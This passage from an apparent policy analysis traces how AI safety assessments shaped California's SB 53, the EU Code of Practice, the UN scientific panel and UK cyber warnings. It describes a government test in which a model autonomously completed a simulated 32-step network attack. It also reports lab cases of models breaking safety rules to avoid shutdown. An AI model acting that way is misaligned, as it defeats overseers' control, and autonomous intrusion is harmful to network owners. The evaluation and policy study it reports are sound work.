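They use the dilemma to argue that, since policymakers lack evidence, the state should adopt measures that produce more of it, such as public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. These measures appeal to policymakers facing the dilemma because they cost less than strict safety rules and should make later decisions better informed. Disclosure and incident reporting became central to SB 53.

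The working group had grounds for its advice besides the International AI Safety Report, so its use of the report does not show that the report led indirectly to the law. The group drew on histories of tobacco companies that hid research on smoking and energy companies that understood global warming while publicly stressing the uncertainty. It also cited earlier writing on policies that generate evidence. Newsom had demanded an empirical analysis before the January 2025 edition came out. Without the international report, the group would have lacked a convenient statement of the problem and a source with wide international backing, but it could probably have made the same case for transparency.

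The two projects also shared people. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer on the California report, belonged to the international report's writing group, and Bengio reviewed the California draft. Some of the common ideas may therefore have come from personal contact rather than from the published text.

### Evidence from after the veto

One section of the California Report covers what had changed since Newsom rejected SB 1047. The International AI Safety Report came out in the middle of that period, but Bommasani and colleagues took only one point from it in this section. They wrote that much of the recent progress came from models that reason through a problem in several steps, using more computing power while they work on an answer.

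Most of the new evidence on danger came from system cards, the documents companies publish with a new model to describe it and its test results. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The working group also cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists.

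In July, Assembly staff quoted two of these findings, the Google and OpenAI passages, citing the California Report, to argue that SB 53 focused too much on testing procedures. Companies were judging danger by *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs extra protection, and the bill did not require them to disclose these thresholds. Wiener agreed to an amendment requiring disclosure, and the final law includes a requirement to describe such thresholds.

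This comes close to direct use. Staff named specific findings and explained why they mattered, and the author changed the bill. But the findings came from private companies and reached the committee through a state report. The international report could not have supplied them, because the companies' documents appeared after its evidence deadline. Staff also described such thresholds as common in the industry, so somebody might have proposed the amendment without the California Report.

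### Who received the credit

SB 53's backers credited the working group. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy organisation that co-sponsored the bill, announced on 9 July that new provisions drew on the group's recommendations. After the legislature passed the bill in September, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* again credited the group and quoted its passage on growing evidence of weapons risks and loss of control, but did not mention the International AI Safety Report. When Newsom signed the bill, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) also highlighted the Californian experts.

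Wiener had a political reason to credit the governor's experts generously. The governor had vetoed his last bill, SB 1047, for lacking evidence, and the experts had now provided some. Wiener needed the governor's signature, so citing them would have made sense even if he had planned every provision beforehand. SB 1047 had already included safety protocols, whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

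Some details of the July bill are harder to explain as courtesy to the governor. The working group had recommended requiring AI developers to report harmful incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. The bill required developers to report and allowed members of the public to do so. The group also wanted the state to be able to revise the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers, and the bill gave the attorney general that power. Direct use of the California Report is the best explanation for these parts of the bill, because the group's advice came before the rewrite, the committee quoted it beside the matching provisions, and several of the matches are specific.

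Other July changes came from elsewhere. The committee took a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, meant to spare startups, from a proposal by Anthropic. It also compared the bill's 15-day reporting deadline with the 72-hour deadline in a New York bill, and Wiener later agreed to faster reporting of imminent threats.

The California Report met several of the conditions that Weiss set for direct use. The governor had asked for it, it offered principles that a drafter could turn into provisions, and it arrived while the bill could still be amended. The international report met few of these conditions and was never intended to settle the contents of a state bill.

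### The September analysis and the signed law

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) has the same title as the July analysis but is for the 11 September hearing. Its opening no longer includes the quotation or the remark about Newsom and the dilemma. Staff kept the quotation in the background section, along with the definition of artificial general intelligence and the three risk categories. The comments in another late California Legislature analysis open with the same shorter history, also without the quotation.

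Staff needed the opening pages for a long list of amendments that had narrowed the bill, so the change does not show that they had lost faith in the report. The amendments removed the requirement for outside audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and ended the attorney general's power to change which companies the law covered. In July the committee had written that the bill contained "major provisions and recommendations" from the working group, but in September it wrote "some" instead of "major".

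These cuts suggest that expert advice had limited influence once bargaining began. In testimony recorded by CalMatters, Adam Billen, who spoke in favor of the bill, attributed the last amendments to negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. He thought that some of them, such as new disclosure duties for smaller developers, brought the bill closer to the working group's advice. But the group had stressed independent evaluation, and the audits were cut. It had also warned against using ordinary measures of company size to decide whom to regulate, and the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. Business groups quoted that warning in a letter asking for changes, so both sides used the California Report to support their positions.

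Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its rules apply to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The main requirements, in the text held by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI legislation, are these:

- Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must review it at least once a year.
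- Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model by the time of its release. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
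- Large developers must regularly send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and sets up a group to plan CalCompute. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law sets no general safety standard that a model must meet before release.

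None of these operative rules depends on the International AI Safety Report's definitions. The closest match to its terms is in the findings, the opening statements where legislators explain why they are acting. Two findings refer to the working group or its report. In another, legislators warn of catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

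The January 2025 edition had grouped those three dangers, along with effects on jobs, as risks with emerging evidence. The working group repeated the grouping in almost the same words. Wiener's statement for the bill, which also appears in another California Legislature analysis, quoted the working group's version, and the July draft of the findings included it. So part of the international report's description of AI risk very probably made it into the law, though without attribution.

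Legislators weakened the sentence before passing it. The July draft cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, while the signed law says "there is concern" about such risks. Legislators kept the list of dangers but removed the claim about evidence, the part a scientific report was best placed to support.

| Borrowed material | California Report | July analysis | September analysis | Signed law |
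|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence dilemma | Quoted, then used to argue for transparency | Quoted in the opening and again in the background | Quoted in the background only | Not in the findings |
| Three risk categories | Summarised | Taken over, mostly in the California Report's words | Kept | Malicious use and malfunctions named in one finding |
| Definition of artificial general intelligence | Quoted | Quoted | Quoted | No definition |
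| Hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as a group | Repeated almost word for word | In Wiener's statement and the draft findings | Not repeated as a group | In one finding |

### The comparison with New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is some evidence of what California might have done without either report. Both houses of New York's legislature had passed it by July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that it, too, required large developers to write safety plans, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. The New York bill was stricter in several respects, with annual audits and penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offences.

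The working group noted that New York and Illinois were considering bills to make frontier companies publish safety protocols and undergo audits, so American legislators were already discussing such ideas before the California Report was final. California would probably have considered a disclosure law anyway, especially since Wiener was in the Senate and SB 1047 provided a starting point. The working group's more likely contribution was to shape particular provisions and give Newsom a bill he could sign after vetoing SB 1047.

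The committee compared the two bills' requirements but not their drafters' sources, so the comparison doesn't show whether anyone in Albany relied on the International AI Safety Report. Other legislatures may not quote the report as heavily as California's did.

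## Influence through people and new institutions: summits, the EU code and the UN panel

A report can affect policy through the people who worked on it, even if no official reads it. Rishi Bommasani and Yoshua Bengio, for example, both worked on the International AI Safety Report and California's report. An expert who has spent a year weighing the evidence may later help draft a code of practice, and will bring the report's ideas along. Governments that like how an assessment is organized may also set up a similar institution elsewhere.

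This kind of influence is hard to distinguish from the effect of the document itself. Suppose a cardiologist chairs a national review of blood-pressure drugs and later joins the committee that writes the prescribing rules, and the rules match the review. The review may have persuaded the committee, or the cardiologist may have told both groups what she already thought, in which case the rules would have been the same without the review. Her views would then be a *common cause* of the review and the rules, making it look as if one had produced the other. A citation would not show which explanation is right, because she would naturally cite her own review.

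### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which led to an international network of AI safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work towards capability thresholds for severe risks, such as models that could help people obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. Sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with their own thresholds.

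The interim report had discussed both dangers but made no recommendations, so the plan to set thresholds probably came from somewhere else, most likely from companies. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite risk policies from 2023 in which Anthropic and OpenAI had already referred to tests for dangerous abilities. The drafters in Seoul could have taken the method from those policies and used the report, at most, to confirm that the dangers were serious enough to address.

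The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared twelve days before the Paris summit of February 2025. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and its closing statement dealt mainly with access to AI, sustainability, jobs and AI in the public interest. The statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but it did not mention the report or set the thresholds that ministers had promised to work on.

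About sixty countries signed, including China and India, but the United Kingdom and the United States did not. A British government spokesperson said that the UK agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and was too weak on national security. The US government gave no comparably detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British complaint about security fits the report's emphasis on weapons and hacking, but it also fits the government's own priorities at the time, since it added "Security" to the name of its testing institute three days after the summit.

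India hosted the next summit in February 2026, about two weeks after the second edition came out. This time the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the declaration, along with dozens of other countries. The declaration focused on spreading AI's benefits through skills, shared resources and economic growth, and relied on voluntary measures for safety.

Between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, the report's evidence of danger grew, while governments' promises about dangerous models became less specific. If the report had been driving the summits, one would expect the promises to have become more specific. A new American administration and hosts with different priorities explain the outcomes better. The summits probably helped the report more than it influenced them, since they gave it a mandate, a deadline and an audience of ministers.

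### The EU Code of Practice

Influence through people is more likely in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, because some of the report's leaders helped to write it. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the work on its safety and security chapter, with six vice chairs. One vice chair was Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the report's January 2025 edition. Drafting of the code began in autumn 2024, while the report's team was finishing that edition, and ended in July 2025.

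The Code explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test each model against that limit, and release it only if every risk is low enough. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies that follow the Code are complying with the Act. Meta refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support. The Code therefore affects what large companies do.

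Every signatory must assess four risks. All four have counterparts in the January 2025 edition and in recital 110 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that legislators agreed on before the report's first full edition existed.

| Risk in the Code | International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | AI Act, recital 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Malicious use: biological and chemical weapons | The same four kinds |
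| Cyber offence | Malicious use: cyberattacks | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Harmful manipulation | Malicious use: manipulation of public opinion | Disinformation |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Issues of control; models that copy themselves |

Where the Act and the report differ, the Code mostly follows the Act. Like the Act, it groups radiological and nuclear risks with chemical and biological ones, whereas the report's category covers only chemical and biological risks. The Code also takes the term "systemic risk" from the Act, where it means severe, large-scale harm from the most capable models. In the report, the term covers the effects of wide use, none of which is among the Code's four risks.

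Bengio may not have had much to do with the list. The EU divided the safety work among three groups, with Samwald's covering risk identification, Schaake's covering companies' internal governance, and Bengio's covering technical safeguards. If Bengio and Privitera brought lessons from the report into the Code, they more likely did so in the sections on safeguards. More than a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups also commented on the drafts, so no chair could simply write down their own opinions.

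The Code also names bodies whose advice companies should take into account when they list risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these are the EU's AI Office, a scientific panel and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, where their guidance has official endorsement. The International AI Safety Report is not on the list, so it lacks the formal place in the EU's system held by the network, which grew out of the summit agreement in Seoul.

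Recital 110 does evidently borrow from the Bletchley Declaration. It says that international approaches have drawn attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is the declaration's wording. EU negotiators finished the main bargaining over the Act about five weeks after the Bletchley summit. The declaration is a diplomatic text, and the British papers behind the summit influenced the Act only to the extent that they had influenced the declaration.

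### Where the UN panel came from

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI resembles a larger version of the International AI Safety Report's group of experts. Its members assess the science, serve in a personal capacity and leave policy choices to governments. Bengio is one of its two chairs. The resemblance suggests but does not establish that the UN copied the Bletchley arrangement.

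The UN panel grew out of a different set of documents, produced by the UN itself. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) traces them back to a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which was proposed in the Secretary-General's 2020 plan for digital cooperation. In September 2024 this body recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Governments adopted both proposals in the Global Digital Compact later that month, and the General Assembly established the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325.

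Sunak and the UN advisory body both looked to the UN's climate panel as a model. Guterres announced the advisory body's members on the day Sunak proposed his expert panel. The two projects could easily have arrived at similar designs independently.

The UN panel can publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports, much as the International AI Safety Report has its Key Updates. This feature was not borrowed from the report, because the resolution provided for the briefs in August 2025, before the first Key Update came out in October.

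The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls other expert assessments valuable but limited by geography, subject or lack of continuity, and stresses that it is the only standing UN body with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI. The panel has an interest in setting itself apart, but its membership does differ from that of other assessments. The General Assembly appointed 40 experts from all five of the UN's regional groups for three-year terms. The earlier report may still have helped by showing that scientists from rival countries could agree on a text about AI. The UN would have known this at first hand because, as Bengio and colleagues note, it had a nominee on that report's advisory panel.

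The day before the new bodies were launched in September 2025, the United States told the Security Council that it opposed all multilateral governance of AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) judged the new arrangements "mostly powerless", though able to set agendas.

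### What the panel reported

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. It warns mainly that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone can measure or control them. It says there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will follow instructions, and it cites laboratory cases in which models broke safety rules to avoid being shut down. Governments depend largely on the test data that developers choose to share.

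Much of the rest concerns inequality between countries. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. Current models work poorly in most of the world's 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The resolution excludes military uses of AI from the panel's work.

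The UN panel's report clearly draws on the International AI Safety Report. It uses the term "evidence dilemma" in its executive summary and again in its governance chapter, where it cites the 2026 edition. It also relies on that edition for the claim that assurances of safety depend largely on developers' goodwill. This is conceptual use, because the panel adopted a way of describing the problem. But the International AI Safety Report was one source among many, and only three of the panel's 386 references are to it or its updates.

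The dilemma shifted a little with each retelling, towards an argument for acting quickly. The original warned of risks in both acting early and waiting. In its executive summary, the panel warns only that the evidence may arrive too late. Its governance chapter also mentions decisions made with "insufficient scientific grounding", but not the risk of being stuck with bad rules. UN India's *AI explained*, a page for the general public, describes only the danger of delay. Guterres went further when the report came out, saying that "the cost of waiting is rising", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

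### Did the Geneva dialogue act on it?

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the report came out. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. The meeting opened with a presentation of the panel's findings. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that speakers shared the panel's concern about the gap between capabilities and safeguards.

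The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says that delegates discussed the panel's findings under four themes: the opportunities of AI, gaps in access and capacity, safety and trust, and human rights. But the findings were fitted into an existing agenda. The Global Network Initiative says the same themes had structured the preparatory talks since January, before the panel had met.

The two ambassadors who chaired the dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary. The extract on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists four areas of emerging agreement:

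- AI holds great promise, if countries weigh the risks and build "capacity, not access alone".
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation.
- Governments and companies must respect human rights, and in particular protect children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The phrase about capacity is the closest match to the panel's report, which has a section arguing that the AI divide "is not just about access". The phrase may well come from the report, but developing countries had been asking for help with capacity long before July, and the topic was on the dialogue's agenda from the start. The four points leave out the panel's main warning, that safeguards are falling behind.

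The governments' statements show a similar preference. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars writing in EJIL: Talk!, found that universal access to AI technology was the only recurring theme that might produce commitments. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights, while the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not use the term. The scholars found very little in the statements about where countries might work to keep AI from endangering peace and security.

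The most concrete result was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes as a way to link existing governance initiatives and develop shared safety baselines. The proposal addresses the panel's finding that existing venues were partial and ad hoc. But the General Assembly had made cooperation between national approaches one of the UN dialogue's purposes a year earlier, so delegates did not need new evidence to suggest it.

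The panel informed the dialogue, but nobody has documented a decision that followed from it. Calling this non-use would be harsh, because the dialogue could not make binding decisions and foreign ministries had only five days to digest the report. The next meeting, in New York in May 2027, will be a fairer test, because by then governments will have had the preliminary report for ten months and the panel is due to deliver a fuller one.

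### If Bengio were the common cause

Bengio turns up in nearly every case so far, but his power over the texts varied a good deal.

| Period | Bengio's role | Who else controlled the text |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One of eight outside reviewers of the main Bletchley paper | The UK government, which wrote it |
| Since late 2023 | Chair of the International AI Safety Report | A large writing group, though he has final responsibility |
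| 2024–2025 | One of three chairs for the EU Code's safety chapter | Two other chairs, six vice chairs and the European Commission |
| 2025 | Reviewer of California's draft report | The governor's working group |
| 2026 | Co-chair of the UN panel | Maria Ressa and 38 other members |

He held strong views before any of this work began. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in May he signed the statement on extinction risk that Sunak later quoted. That August, before the International AI Safety Report existed, Guterres appointed him to a UN scientific advisory board. Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead California's working group, was also appointed. Chairing the International AI Safety Report may have added to his standing, but he was already one of the best-known computer scientists in the world.

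If his views were the common cause, his concerns should appear in documents he worked on, whether or not they cite the report, and even in those written before it. Bodies without him should show less interest in those concerns. The documents should also resemble his public statements more than they resemble the report, which is careful to record disagreement. If the report itself influenced policy, its particular phrases and definitions should turn up among people who had no connection with him.

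Some of the evidence fits the first account. The Bletchley paper covered loss of control before the report existed. The UN panel's co-chairs also seem to have brought their own concerns to its work. The panel's line about the lack of scientific guarantees closely resembles Bengio's warning, made in his own name on the day of publication, that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His co-chair Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, has argued for years that societies cannot function without shared facts, and the ITU quotes her as saying, "Without facts you can't have truth." The panel devotes a whole section to how AI can erode "the shared reality", a topic that is much less prominent in the International AI Safety Report.

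A fair share of the resemblance between these documents probably comes from specialists across the field reading the same studies, and would remain without Bengio. Neither the EU Code nor the UN report calls for the pause he endorsed in 2023. His worries are also widely shared. EU legislators had included the risks of weapons, hacking and loss of control in the AI Act before he chaired anything in Brussels, and they could draw on the Bletchley Declaration, company policies and many other experts.

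The best evidence that the report itself had influence still comes from California. The Assembly staff who quoted the phrase "evidence dilemma" had no apparent tie to Bengio and seem to have worked partly from the report. The same phrase in the UN report is much weaker evidence, because the panel's co-chair had been using it for more than a year and would probably have brought it to the first meeting himself.

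## Direct use: AI Security Institute tests and the UK cyber warnings of 2026

In April 2026, two UK ministers sent businesses a letter warning them about AI-assisted hacking. They based part of the warning on AISI's test of a single model, which its developer had announced only eight days earlier, and they named the institute and repeated its findings. The Bletchley, Californian and UN cases contain no route from a government test to a government act as short or as well documented, although the letter only gave advice.

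### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the company claimed that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, some decades old. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave access to technology companies that joined a programme to find and fix such flaws, so most outsiders could not check this claim.

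The AI Security Institute (AISI) did have access to the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The simpler ones were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

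Each of these challenges tests one skill in isolation, but a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also used a *cyber range*, a simulated network. The range, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from the first reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in each. It was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of the ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

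Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, using a 95 percent confidence interval. But the exact rate matters less than the fact that the model could carry out the whole attack without human help.

AISI also explained why its range was easier than a real target. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had got inside, and that its ability against well-defended ones was not yet known. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its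 skill with industrial equipment.

The test might also have understated the danger. The model's results were still improving when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected them to improve further with a larger token budget.

### From the announcement to the warnings

| Date in 2026 | Event | Reference to AISI's tests | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | None | None |
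| Week of 13 April | AISI publishes its results | | None |
| 15 April | Ministers' open letter to business leaders | Names AISI and gives two findings | None |
| 21 April | Ofcom's letter to operators of essential services | Names AISI and cites the open letter | Reminder of existing duties |
| 15 May | Joint statement by the financial authorities | AISI not named in the text | Reminder of existing rules |
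| 12 June | Government paper on trials of AI in cyber defence | Names AISI's evaluations | None |

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* places AISI's publication and the open letter in the same week. Ministers could have seen the findings before publication, because Liz Kendall, one of the letter's two signatories, was the technology secretary and AISI is part of her department.

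In their letter, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals and that this was now changing. Kendall and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly and firms to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic security. They also asked firms to follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend their networks, and to join its free warning service.

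techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* directs readers to two NCSC posts as well as the letter, one on why defenders had to be ready for frontier AI and one by its director of national resilience. The NCSC had been working on the subject before AISI published the Mythos results. As AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* explains, the two bodies had written a post together on how defenders could use AI to strengthen systems and detect threats.

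### What the letter took from AISI

The timing fits direct use of AISI's work, and the documentary evidence for it is very clear. It is harder to tell which parts of the letter match something specific to that work, and whether ministers would have written the letter without it.

Two claims in the letter depend on AISI. The first is that Mythos Preview was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the institute had assessed before. Only someone who had run the same tests on many models could make this comparison, and Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview. The second is that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

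The eight-month figure in the second claim comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. AISI asked experts how long a person would need for each hacking task, then worked out the length of task that a model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length was doubling roughly every eight months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. Doubling every four months would multiply it by eight.

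Kendall and Jarvis wrote of "frontier model capabilities" in general, but the measure covers only the length of hacking tasks. AISI had also called eight months an upper bound, so the true pace in 2025 may have been faster and the acceleration smaller than the letter implied. Readers in the industry still took the number seriously. Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security company Huntress told Computing it was the detail that "should stop every leader in their tracks".

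Most of this acceleration was known before Mythos Preview appeared. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI had already cut its estimate to 4.7 months in February. If the trend alone had been enough to prompt this letter, ministers could have sent it two months earlier, so Anthropic's announcement and the press coverage of it probably determined the timing. OpenAI may have added to the pressure the evening before the letter, when it announced that it would expand its own programme of hacking tools for vetted users.

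The three requests do not depend on the test. Kendall and Jarvis said the steps were the same ones the government recommended against traditional attacks. A finding that models could now take over weakly defended networks is a good reason to take old advice more seriously, but the government could have given it even if Mythos Preview had scored half as well.

New Zealand's government did not have AISI in one of its departments, but it also gave its business leaders a warning and conventional advice. Its National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on frontier AI products for defenders and business leaders. The agency's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* mentions Mythos Preview by name. Its *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* advises senior leaders to ask their security teams how they find and manage weaknesses, and recommends effective security controls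 as the best defence. This is only a rough comparison, because AISI's results were public and New Zealand's officials could have read them.

If AISI had found Mythos Preview no better at hacking than Opus 4.6, Kendall could still have written to businesses about Anthropic's announcement, but she could not have told them that her own testers had confirmed a large jump. Her officials might well have advised her to wait. The test gave the government a reason to believe Anthropic's claims about its own product and to pass them on under two ministers' names.

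The ministers also used the letter for some self-promotion, describing AISI as the most advanced body of its kind in any government and mentioning a cyber security bill and an action plan that were already on the way. To that extent they used the result to justify existing policy. But much of the letter's argument for acting now relies on the comparison between models and the claim about speed, and both came from AISI. Direct use therefore best describes how the warning got its content and urgency, though Anthropic probably had more influence than AISI on the decision to send it.

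### Ofcom and the financial regulators

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services six days after the ministers did. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) cited AISI's evaluation and the open letter. She asked operators to assess the risks from frontier models and to take "appropriate mitigating action", in line with their security duties and existing guidance. She said Ofcom would contact them later to review their progress and see where they had to do more.

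The ministers had called the model "substantially" more capable than its predecessors, while Natalie Black, who runs Ofcom's infrastructure group, called it "incrementally" more capable at exploiting weaknesses. AISI used neither word and described the model as "a step up". Despite her milder wording, Black went on to call the result a clear escalation and asked for action.

Ofcom's letter shows how a finding can have more practical effect as it moves through government. A retailer could ignore the ministers' letter without breaking any rule, but essential operators already had legal security duties, and their regulator was now telling them to consider frontier AI when meeting those duties. Black made it harder for an operator to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the threat, though she created no new duty. AISI's test is part of the stated basis for Ofcom's letter, but the ministers'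 letter may have been the more immediate cause.

The link is weaker in finance. On 15 May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They asked firms to ensure that boards understood the risk, to fix more weaknesses and fix them faster, to manage risks from suppliers and open-source software, and to prepare to recover quickly. They also judged that current models exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and lower cost. That goes further than AISI's April post, which made no overall comparison with skilled people.

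The statement's text does not name AISI, and the only possible direct trace is a hyperlink on the words about capabilities, which Neopay's *FCA, Bank of England and Treasury joint statement on frontier AI models* reproduces. Bank of England's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026) lists further guidance from the NCSC, including its post on why defenders need to be ready for frontier AI. AISI's work may have reached the regulators through that guidance.

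They also had the developer as a source. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that the Bank's governor asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for threats to the financial system, on the weaknesses Mythos had found in that system's defences. Anthropic agreed. A regulator who can question the developer directly has less need for a government test, although the developer has an interest in how people see its model.

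A footnote to the joint statement says that it was not meant to introduce new expectations, but lawyers advised firms to pay attention to it anyway. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) called it a clear signal of how the FCA would expect firms to apply existing rules. The statement has more force than advice but less than regulation, because a supervisor who later finds a bank unprepared can cite it.

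The cyber security bill that Kendall and Jarvis mentioned would create binding rules, but they described it as already before Parliament, so the Mythos test cannot have prompted it. It was still a bill in October, when Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government would consider how it could better protect essential services against new threats.

### Had the early claims overstated the threat?

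The first reason for scepticism is that taking over an undefended practice network in three attempts out of ten does not show that a model can break into a bank's network. The technology department (DSIT) and the NCSC made a similar point in June. Their paper *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) cited AISI's evaluations as evidence of rapid progress but cautioned that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding. The two bodies were exploring how to use frontier models in the government's own cyber defence, where they could observe the models on real systems.

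Sceptics also gained some evidence over the summer. Martin (2026) wrote in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had issued security fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, the NCSC's chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had still not seen a matching increase in the exploitation of weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A GCHQ interviewee in BCS's *Securing the age of AI* described attackers who used AI as moving "faster, not necessarily smarter".

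On 24 November, however, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. The agency added that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them no new abilities. It mostly blamed freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

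These reports support the ministers' view that AI made attacks faster and cheaper. The ministers' advice to attend to basic security was also sound, since the attackers were using familiar weaknesses. But the reports support the sceptics in that the rise did not come from criminals using Mythos Preview to invent new attacks. The ministers' larger claim, that AI was taking over work that had needed rare expertise, had more support from tests than from incidents.

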